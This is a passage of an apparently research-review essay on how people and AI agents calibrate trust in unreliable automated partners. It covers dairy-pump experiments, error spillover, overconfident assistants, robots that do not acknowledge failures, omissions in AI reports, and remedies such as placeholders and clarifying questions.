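| Type of error | Trust, by pump error | Score, by pump error | Trust, by display error | Score, by display error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 95.1 | 83.0 | 93.5 |
| Constant, 10 percent too high | 76.3 | 90.8 | 79.0 | 94.4 |
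| Random | 80.3 | 94.9 | 74.9 | 92.8 |

The display results fit the original idea, since trust was lowest when the display was randomly wrong. However, only the difference between the exact and the randomly wrong display was statistically reliable. The pump results suggest the opposite, since trust rose over time with the exact pump and the randomly wrong one, but not reliably with the one that made a constant error.

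The scores help explain this. Students processed less milk when the pump made a constant error, so they can't have fully corrected for it. In interviews afterwards, nine of the twelve said they had noticed errors but couldn't say how the pump's errors differed from the display's.

The students also had less opportunity to discover that the error was regular. They left the pump on automatic 64 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent in the original experiment, so they made fewer requests of their own to compare with the results. Lee also suspects that the original dairy ran at a higher flow rate, which would have made the errors larger and easier to see. With only nine students, chance could also explain some of the disagreement. Still, both experiments are consistent with the idea that a regular error is easier to tolerate only if people discover the regularity.

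*Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), a published replication, also contradicts Muir and Moray, but on a different claim. Muir and Moray had concluded that new operators base their trust at first on faith in how the machine will cope in future, and only later on how dependable and predictable it seems. The replication found that dependability, not faith, best predicted trust. This result doesn't settle whether people tolerate constant errors better than random ones.

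### Whether one faulty part lowers trust in the others

Muir and Moray also found that when operators came to distrust one function of an automatic component, they trusted another function of the same component less. But they didn't extend this distrust to an independent component of the dairy or to other systems.

This is almost the reverse of what happened in the building game, where doubt spread from one partner to the next but not to the first partner's complete instructions, possibly because a machine's functions often depend on each other. An operator who can't trust the display has a harder time checking the pump, so has good reason to trust the pump less. A builder, by contrast, can check each stated detail separately.

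Later experiments found that distrust also spreads between separate components. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people watch two gauges while steering a simulated drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, one more reliable than the other. Participants combined their experience of both aids into a single impression of the system instead of judging each aid separately.

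Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, review the conflicting results and suggest some reasons for them. In the experiments where distrust spread, people often had little time or a second task, like the steering in the drone flight, so they may not have had enough attention to keep track of each component separately. Some of the few experiments in which people judged components separately lasted several days, which gave participants more time to learn which component was at fault.

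Making components easier to tell apart hasn't reliably stopped an unreliable one from lowering trust in the rest. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues (2018) in which four drones differed in colour, size and wing shape, but one unreliable drone still lowered trust in the others. In another experiment, by Walliser and colleagues (2016), participants received feedback on each component's performance. They trusted the reliable components more than the unreliable one, but still less than they should have.

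Lopez and colleagues had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or by asking a voice assistant. Half of the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant, with its own name and voice, for each room. Everything worked for the first 12 rounds. In the next 48 rounds, the living room lights failed 40 percent of the time. Students rated their trust in each room's system from 0 to 100 after each stage.

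| Assistants and rooms | Trust before | Trust after | Use before | Use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice, living room | 47 | 21 | 35% | 28% |
| One voice, other rooms | 46 | 65 | 34% | 51% |
| Four voices, living room | 45 | 24 | 35% | 22% |
| Four voices, other rooms | 45 | 42 | 36% | 35% |

Students didn't need separate voices to work out which room was faulty. Their trust in the other rooms stayed about the same with four voices and rose with one. Lopez and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that students with one assistant were judging the system as a whole, because a fault in one room changed their ratings of the others. But it isn't spillover as defined here, which would require trust in the working rooms to fall.

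Students may have come to trust the reliable rooms more because those rooms looked better next to a bad one. They may also have been too cautious at first, giving perfectly working lights only about 46 points, and become more trusting with experience. A group whose lights never failed would have helped to separate these explanations, but neither explains why the increase occurred only with one voice. The assistant's own reports may have contributed. After a failure, it told students that it could not adjust the living room lights correctly. Students with one assistant therefore heard the same voice report failures in one room and successes in the others, which may have made the reports of success more believable. With four voices, the assistants for the other rooms had no failures to report.

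Lopez and colleagues conclude that the number of voices affected trust but not use. However, use may have followed trust, because only students with one assistant used it more in the reliable rooms, according to the table. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but individual students varied so much that the test could easily have missed a real difference. The task was also very easy and had no penalty for mistakes, so students had little reason to depend on the assistant.

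### Learning which tasks an AI is bad at

The same chatbot corrects grammar, plans trips and answers questions about pictures. It may be much better at one of these tasks than another, but users can't see separate parts for each. To rely on it selectively, they have to learn its error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues (2019) found that people's ideas about what an AI can do affect how well they work with it, because they use these ideas to decide when to accept or override its recommendations.

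Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how people learn which tasks an AI does reliably. They told 240 people that a single AI assistant would help with three kinds of task, but scripted its answers to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel plans and 90 percent on pictures. Participants did ten problems of each kind, with the order of the tasks varying between people. For each problem, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

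People's confidence in the AI partly carried over from one job to the next. Each extra 10 points of confidence at the end of a job predicted 3 to 4 extra points at the start of the next. For example, if one person thought the AI was right 85 percent of the time after the picture questions, and another thought 45 percent after the grammar questions, their estimates would be about 12 to 16 points apart when they started planning trips. Part of this link could be because some people were more optimistic about AI throughout, although the analysis allowed for differences between people.

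Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating a complete reset of trust as the rational response to a new job. An AI that gets most grammar questions wrong might be a poor system overall, and a user who hasn't yet seen it plan a trip has little else to go on. As with the imaginary listener in the probability model, it is sensible to carry over some distrust until the user has seen how well the AI does the new job.

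The spillover may last longer than that, because people learned slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared each change in people's estimates with the change that Bayes' rule would require:

change in estimate = (result − current estimate) / (strength of starting belief + number of answers seen)

People changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the AI gets 70 percent of grammar questions right, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen four answers. If the AI then gets three out of ten right, they should lower their estimate to 41 percent. With half that change, they would lower it only to about 56 percent.

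This matters for reliance as well as reported beliefs, because people decided whether to let the AI answer mainly based on how accurate they thought it was. Someone who would get half of the grammar questions right alone should stop delegating them if they think the AI gets 41 percent right, but might continue if they think it gets 56 percent right.

These results don't contradict those of Lopez and colleagues. Trust spread between jobs before people had seen the AI attempt the new job, whereas the students with smart lights gave their final ratings after 48 rounds of feedback on every room they had used. People can start with a general impression and become selective later. The AI's errors within each job were also in random positions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed a narrower pattern, such as errors only on long sentences.

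People also sometimes let one AI's failures affect how they treat other AIs. Biswas and colleagues cite a finding by Richardson and colleagues that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. They also describe an experiment by Manoli and colleagues in which people who saw an AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to AI systems in general, more than they did with humans. Muir and Moray's operators didn't extend their distrust to other systems, but they were judging particular machines in a dairy and may have had less reason to see them as the same kind of thing.

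### An assistant that sounds surer than it should

A pump display that always reads 10 percent too high misleads users about the pump, while an AI assistant that always sounds too sure misleads them about how likely its answers are to be right. If the assistant overstates its confidence in a predictable way, users could learn to correct for that without ignoring what it says.

Suppose an assistant begins half of its answers with "definitely" and the other half with "probably". Its "definitely" answers are right 80 percent of the time and its "probably" answers 55 percent, while the user would be right 65 percent of the time without help. A user who takes both words at face value accepts every answer and is right 67.5 percent of the time. A user who learns how accurate each kind of answer is accepts only the "definitely" answers, handles the other questions alone, and is right 72.5 percent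 of the time. A user who stops using the assistant is right 65 percent of the time, which is worse than accepting every answer.

The user can make this correction because the assistant is at least more accurate when it sounds surer. If it began every answer with "definitely", its tone would carry no information, and the user could learn only its average accuracy.

Overconfidence is also harder to isolate than a missing colour. A message that leaves out a colour is still true in other respects, but a user usually discovers that an assistant was too sure because its answer was wrong, so the error is evidence against both its tone and its content. A single error doesn't prove overconfidence either, since an assistant that is right 95 percent of the time when it says "definitely" will occasionally be wrong. Three errors in ten such answers are much stronger evidence, because that assistant would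 make three or more only about 1 percent of the time, while one that is right 80 percent of the time would do so about 32 percent of the time.

The dairy experiments avoid part of this problem because they varied the display separately from the pump. Lee reports that display errors affected operators' overall trust in the pump in the original experiment. In Lee's own experiment, a randomly wrong display lowered that trust by about 8 points. Doubts about a machine's reports can therefore lower people's opinion of the machine, even if it works just as well. This is reasonable when the reports are the main way to check the machine, as they often are for someone who asks an assistant a question they can't answer themselves.

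But the dairy experiments can't show how quickly people learn to discount an assistant's tone, because an operator can compare a flow rate with the level in the tank, while "definitely" has no exact meaning to check. The slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found suggests that it could take many answers, and that people might keep doubting an assistant for some time after its wording improved. However, their participants were judging how often the AI was right, not how sure it sounded.

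### A robot that makes the same mistake again

A machine can also seem overconfident without words. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), a robot sometimes failed to pick up a puzzle piece but kept moving its arm as if it were holding one. The researchers varied whether the robot acknowledged such failures and whether it kept failing in the same way.

Each of the 54 participants solved six puzzles with the robot, taking turns placing pieces on a printed outline. The robot failed once in each of the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It either froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where another shape belonged, or missed the piece it was trying to grasp. It made the same kind of mistake all three times for 18 participants, and one of each kind for the other 36.

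Every participant also saw three reactions from the robot. After one failure, it carried on as if nothing had happened. After another, it apologised that something might have gone wrong and asked the participant to fix any problems. After the remaining failure, it explained exactly what had gone wrong, apologised, and corrected the problem if it had misplaced or missed a piece.

Participants rated the robot after the first puzzle and after each failure. Trust was the average of four ratings, each from 1 to 7, of how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed. Trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 after the first failure. Perceived intelligence, rated from 1 to 5, fell from 4.67 to 4.19.

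After the second failure, ratings rose slightly among people who had seen the same mistake twice and fell slightly among those who had seen two different mistakes. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people attribute a repeated mistake to one faulty part, but take different kinds of mistakes as a sign that the whole robot is unreliable. This distinction resembles the one between pragmatic unreliability and general incompetence, and it would make sense for people to lose less trust in a robot whose problem seems limited.

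The researchers report in their summary that repeated failures of one kind reduced trust and perceived intelligence less than mixed failures did, but the evidence is too weak to support this claim. The difference in trust was not statistically reliable after either the second or the third failure. The difference in perceived intelligence was only just reliable after the second failure and had disappeared by the third.

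The study's design may have hidden a real effect. Only 18 people saw a repeated mistake, and they were divided between three kinds of failure, one of which people considered much less serious than the others. The robot also changed its reaction each time, so people couldn't predict how it would respond even when the failure itself was predictable. Someone might hear it explain that it hadn't closed its gripper properly, then see it do the same thing two puzzles later without comment.

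Acknowledging a failure had a clearer effect. When the robot misplaced or missed a piece, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem than if it carried on without doing so. There was no reliable difference in trust between asking for help and explaining and correcting the mistake. The results for perceived intelligence were similar, except that the improvement from asking for help after misplacing a piece fell just short of being reliable.

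Participants' comments suggest why the robot's silence did harm. One person wrote, "I didn't know what I should do next". Another said of a misplaced piece that "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". If a machine doesn't acknowledge its error, people may not know whether to blame the machine or themselves, so they can't learn which part of its work to doubt. Even a vague admission helps by confirming that the robot was at fault.

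Acknowledging the failure made no reliable difference when the robot froze. There was nothing to repair, and some people had assumed the robot was processing. The researchers suggest that calling the pause a failure may have lowered people's opinion of the robot, but the ratings don't reliably show this.

These results don't show whether people discounted the robot selectively. Participants rated the robot as a whole, so someone who doubted only its grip and someone who doubted everything could give the same rating. The trust scale also asked how consistent the robot was, and people could rate a robot that always makes the same mistake as consistent. Tabatabaei and colleagues didn't measure reliance, for example by letting people choose which pieces to give the robot. A person who had seen it miss several pieces might have given it fewer small pieces to pick up but still let it decide where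 they went.

### Losing trust in a human, an AI and a robot

People may react differently to the same errors depending on who or what makes them. Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022), in *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, compared trust in partners presented as an AI, a human or a social robot. The 156 participants in the analysis, recruited online in Japan, either did mental arithmetic or identified emotions in photographs of faces. They saw their partner's answer to each of 36 problems before giving their own. The partner got the first 12 right, the next 12 wrong and the last 12 right. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 at the start and after every four problems.

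When the errors began, trust dropped most for the AI, less for the robot and least for the human. But people had also trusted the AI more while it was giving correct answers. Once the errors had started, the researchers found no reliable difference in trust between the three partners.

Someone who updates their trust correctly would also lose more of it if they started with more. Suppose people initially expect the AI to be right 90 percent of the time and the human 75 percent, and hold both beliefs as firmly as if they had seen ten answers. Under the formula Biswas and colleagues use, 12 correct answers would raise these estimates to about 95 and 89 percent. Four errors would then lower them to 81 and 75 percent, a drop of 14.7 points for the AI and 13.6 for the human. The higher starting point therefore predicts a slightly larger drop for the AI, but people may also have been especially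 surprised to see an AI make mistakes.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) points out that two machines can have the same trust rating at one moment although trust in one is rising and trust in the other is falling. In Maehigashi's experiment, comparing only the size of the drop makes trust in the AI look more damaged than trust in the human, while comparing only the ratings after the errors makes the two look equally trusted.

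Participants also believed that the human partner had answered the problems earlier, whereas the AI and the robot were working with them in real time. People might react differently to mistakes a partner is making now than to mistakes in someone's old answers.

The experiment didn't directly measure how often people followed each partner's answers. People identified emotions more accurately with a partner than alone, so they evidently used the answers to some extent, but this benefit didn't reliably depend on whether the partner was an AI, a human or a robot. The errors also came in a single block, and no visible feature distinguished them, such as an emotion the partner always misread, so participants could learn that their partner had become unreliable but not which answers to doubt.

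## What selective trust means for teams that include AI

Knowing which messages to doubt can save a team a lot of checking. In an invented example, an AI assistant sends a team 100 reports about machine parts. Seventy are complete, and 98 percent of these are right. The other 30 leave out a condition, such as the temperature above which a part fails. When the team fills the gap with its usual assumption, it is right one time in three. The team loses 10 points each time it acts on a wrong report and 2 points each time it checks a report. Checking always reveals the right answer.

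| What the team does | Cost of checks | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every report | 0 | 214 | 214 |
| Checks every report | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Checks only the incomplete reports | 60 | 14 | 74 |

Checking a report takes 2 points and an error loses 10, so a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 20 percent. That chance is 2 percent for a complete report and 67 percent for an incomplete one. A team that tracks only the assistant's overall error rate, 21.4 percent, has reason to check every report, but it would end up with 126 fewer points than a team that checks only the incomplete ones.

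Some real assistants have a similar pattern of errors. According to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, Grolleau and colleagues (2026) examined 100 clinical summaries from Gemini 2.5 Pro and found invented information in 2 and omissions in 25. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries, and the inaccuracies they reported more often involved missing or confusing information than invented facts.

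### Omissions that nobody can see

To save this much, the team has to recognise which reports are incomplete. A builder who reads "a yellow stack" can see that the height is missing, because every stack has one. But a summary that leaves out a patient's drug allergy may look just like a complete summary of a patient without allergies.

If the team recognises a share v of the incomplete reports and checks only those, its total cost is

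214 − 140v

A team that spots half of them pays 144 points. One that spots fewer than a tenth would do better to check everything.

Language models aren't yet good at spotting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested models that compare a clinical note with a transcript of the consultation. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often a model gave the flawed note a lower score, which guessing would do half the time. Across eight designs, the models succeeded 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission.

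Rewording the instructions and combining several votes didn't solve the problem. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.2 percent of the complete ones. With a checker like that, the team in the example would lose about 170 points, plus the cost of running the checker. Fox's contact address is at Composo, a company that may have a commercial interest in such methods.

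The evidence on how well human readers notice omissions is mixed. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, warns that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice what is missing. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors. Physicians may have a clearer idea of what a note should contain than a team has of what an unfamiliar report should contain.

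### Feedback that hides who was wrong

The team also has to find out that the incomplete reports are causing the trouble. If it learns only that a project failed, it can't tell whether the cause was a missing condition, a false statement or a colleague's mistake. Success can also mislead the team. In the reference game, people seemed to gain confidence in a careless speaker whenever an ambiguous message happened to do no harm.

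In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a team can succeed without identifying an unreliable member. Groups of language models pooled what each agent knew to answer questions about patients or disasters. One agent in each group had false information, and the group's shared notes also contained some. Across 21 combinations of models and settings, the groups answered 64.7 percent of the questions correctly but identified the unreliable agent only 14.3 percent of the time. A supervisor who judged each agent by the group's results would therefore credit the unreliable one with a 64.7 percent success rate.

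Many questions didn't depend on the false facts, which stayed in the notes and could cause errors later. When the researchers had models write broader treatment plans from notes that still contained false facts, 43 percent were inconsistent with plans written from the correct facts.

Wan and colleagues also tested a procedure that compares the agents' conflicting claims, works out which agents to trust and checks each shared fact before answering. It identified the unreliable agent about four times as often on average, and the share of correct answers rose by a relative 17.6 percent. But the procedure starts from conflicts, so it suits false statements better than omissions, which create no conflict when only one agent knows the missing fact.

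### Partners that change and agents that forget

Selective checking also depends on the assistant's habits staying the same, but a developer can replace the underlying model at any time. If an update reduced the accuracy of complete reports from 98 to 70 percent, a team that still accepted them all and checked only the incomplete ones would lose 270 points, more than if it checked everything.

An agent without memory of past sessions may learn within a session that the assistant's omissions are risky, but it has to start again in the next. If each session includes only one incomplete report, the agent never gets to use what it learned, so it accepts every report and loses the full 214 points.

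### What AI agents tell their partners

These problems would matter less if AI agents reliably told their partners what they needed to know. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) tests whether agents share the right facts with the right recipients while keeping others secret, and the best model scored 0.62 out of 1. People struggle with this too. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups discussed much more of the information everyone had than of the information only one member had.

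*Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studies this problem in a building game played by four language models. Three directors each see a different side of a target structure. The builder, who can't see the target, follows one director's instruction per turn by placing or removing a single block. All four see what the builder has built so far.

The researchers call an instruction fully actionable if it meets two conditions. Everything it states must be true of the director's view, and at least one stated fact must not yet be true of the board. The following ratio must also equal 1:

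(stated facts that match the director's view) / (all stated facts + relevant facts left unstated)

For example, a director who has four facts left to convey and correctly states three of them scores 3/4. Adding a false fact lowers the score to 3/5 and also breaks the first condition.

VanderHoeven and colleagues prove that an instruction is fully actionable exactly when it follows all four of Grice's maxims. The proof is straightforward because they define both actionability and the maxims using the same sets of facts. The standard is very strict. An instruction that perfectly describes the next block still counts as incomplete if the director has other blocks left to describe, even though the builder can place only one per turn.

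A better listener can recover more from an incomplete or ambiguous instruction but can't correct a false one. Even then, the listener can fill in an omission only if the context points to the missing detail, which it didn't reliably do with the literal speaker.

In the experiments, communication was a serious obstacle. A single builder that could see all three sides finished with 92 to 93 percent of the structure complete. When directors had to give the instructions, the figure was only 40 to 46 percent, although every agent could still see all three sides. Part of this gap arose because the single builder also received three suggested moves per turn that fitted the target. When each director could see only one side, groups typically finished with 6 to 8 percentage points more of the structure complete than at the start.

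The researchers also prompted the builder, GPT-4.1-mini, to consider whether each instruction was informative, truthful, relevant and clear. When the builder also had a tool that estimated how much each instruction would advance the structure, the prompt raised average progress from 5.8 to 8.7 points with GPT-4.1-mini directing. It made little difference with the newer GPT-5.4-mini directing, perhaps because that model's instructions needed less interpretation. Without the tool, the prompt didn't help the builder follow GPT-4.1-mini's instructions, and few real tasks come with such a tool.

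Instructions that had wrong details or were about a side that was already finished led to more failed moves, but giving two instructions at once did little harm. The researchers used message length to study whether directors said too much or too little, and didn't measure omissions directly. Longer messages from one director model led to more failures with the weaker builder.

A stronger AI builder may make mistakes that are harder for a team to notice. About 23 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's moves scored 0 or 1 on a six-point scale, mostly because the move was illegal or the builder asked for clarification. For the stronger builder, GPT-5.4-mini, that share was only 9 percent, but the share of moves in the top range barely changed, from 25 to 26 percent. Legal moves that were still partly wrong mostly replaced the obvious failures. All of these models are small, and no people took part, so larger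 models or mixed teams may do better.

### Whether people and models develop shared descriptions

People who work together often develop shorthand, so they can say less and still understand each other. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also happens with vision-language models, which can process both pictures and text. A director described 12 similar baskets in order, and a matcher had to find each one among 16. The two could exchange as many messages as they liked, and they did four rounds with the same baskets.

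The 32 human pairs matched about 80 percent of the baskets correctly in the first round and over 90 percent in the last, while using fewer words. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets and a person matched them, accuracy started at about 85 percent but fell by around 15 points per round. The model sometimes described them in the wrong order or added new words to descriptions that had already worked. Some people asked it clarifying questions at first but then gave up.

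A listener can safely fill in what a partner's shorthand leaves out only if the partner uses the shorthand consistently, because otherwise the listener has no stable habit to learn.

However, the researchers had turned off GPT-5.2's step-by-step reasoning to get quick replies. With reasoning off, the accuracy of two copies of GPT-5.2 working together fell from 92 to 77 percent over the four rounds. With it on, their accuracy stayed between 83 and 100 percent, though the researchers ran each setting at most twice. Zeng and colleagues point out that accuracy still didn't improve steadily, but pairs that get nearly everything right have little room to improve. The models' descriptions also remained long and repetitive, which is better evidence against shared shorthand. Pairs of models from different developers did worse, finishing with 8 to 63 percent of the baskets correct.

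### Remedies and the evidence for them

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) directly tests whether more explicit messages help. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent can only report a 50 percent chance of a match, and combining these reports reveals nothing. If they share the connector types instead, they immediately know whether the two match. In a test with 60 orders that were more complicated than this example, teams that combined probabilities were right 44 times, while a model that received the underlying facts was right all 60 times.

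In the invented example, stating every condition would reduce the total loss from 74 to 20 points if the newly completed reports were also 98 percent accurate. But an assistant can state a condition only if it has that information, and the recipient has to read the message correctly. When Chu and Shen gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, it looked up the right answer in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when they let it reason for longer.

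When an agent can't include everything, it could mark what it has left out. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Marking each removed line with a placeholder improved the models' scores by 35.7 percent on average. The models date from early 2025, so newer ones may need less help.

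The researchers knew where to put the placeholders because they had removed the lines themselves, but a careless partner may not realise that anything is missing. A standard form could help by making the partner fill in each field or write "not known", although this is an inference from the placeholder result. Marking an omission can also reveal too much. In an example from *SOTOPIA-TOM*, a personnel agent must not reveal that an employee is on protected leave, and even writing "reason withheld" might reveal the leave.

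The recommendation to keep separate records for each partner and each type of message is also partly an inference. In earlier experiments, a simple calculator helped a model favour the more accurate of two peers, but the calculator gave each peer only one success rate. The invented example shows why two rates per partner would be better. The records should count outcomes instead of relying on a model's description of its partner, since GPT-5.1 wrongly described the pragmatic speaker's instructions as "more explicit". Too many categories would make the records less useful, since 100 reports divided among five partners and four types of message would average only five per record.

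In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), agents asked a clarifying question only when the expected benefit of an answer exceeded the burden on the user. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method did at least as well as the best rules hand-tuned for each task. It depends on good estimates of what the user probably means, and *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) likewise finds that agents need accurate starting probabilities to make such decisions well.

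Telling a model to ask when necessary may not be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training a small model on both when and how to ask worked better than the strongest existing method they tested. These studies concern incomplete requests, not a partner with a known habit. The building game that penalized questions involved both, and the 2025 models didn't adjust their questions well to the speaker.

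Questions also help only if the partner answers them correctly. Suppose that, in the invented example, the team loses 1 point by asking the assistant about a missing condition and 2 points by checking the report. If the assistant answers correctly with probability r, asking loses the team an average of 1 + 10(1 − r) points, which is less than the loss from checking only if r is above 90 percent. The people who gave up questioning GPT-5.2 about the baskets may have similarly concluded that its answers weren't reliable enough to make asking worthwhile.

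Only indirect evidence supports resetting expectations when a partner changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reduced trust in one speaker carried over to the next, which shows why an agent might need a reset. In the delegation scenarios described earlier, some models handled possible changes in a partner's skill well, but the prompt gave the likelihood of those changes, which a team usually has to work out for itself.

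In the invented example, resetting trust after an update matters more than resetting doubt. The team checks every incomplete report, so it would soon notice if the update had made the usual assumption safe. But it never checks complete reports, so it could miss a fall in their accuracy for a long time. Checking the first ten complete reports after an update would lose the team 20 points, but if their accuracy had fallen to 70 percent, the team would have only about a 3 percent chance of finding no errors.
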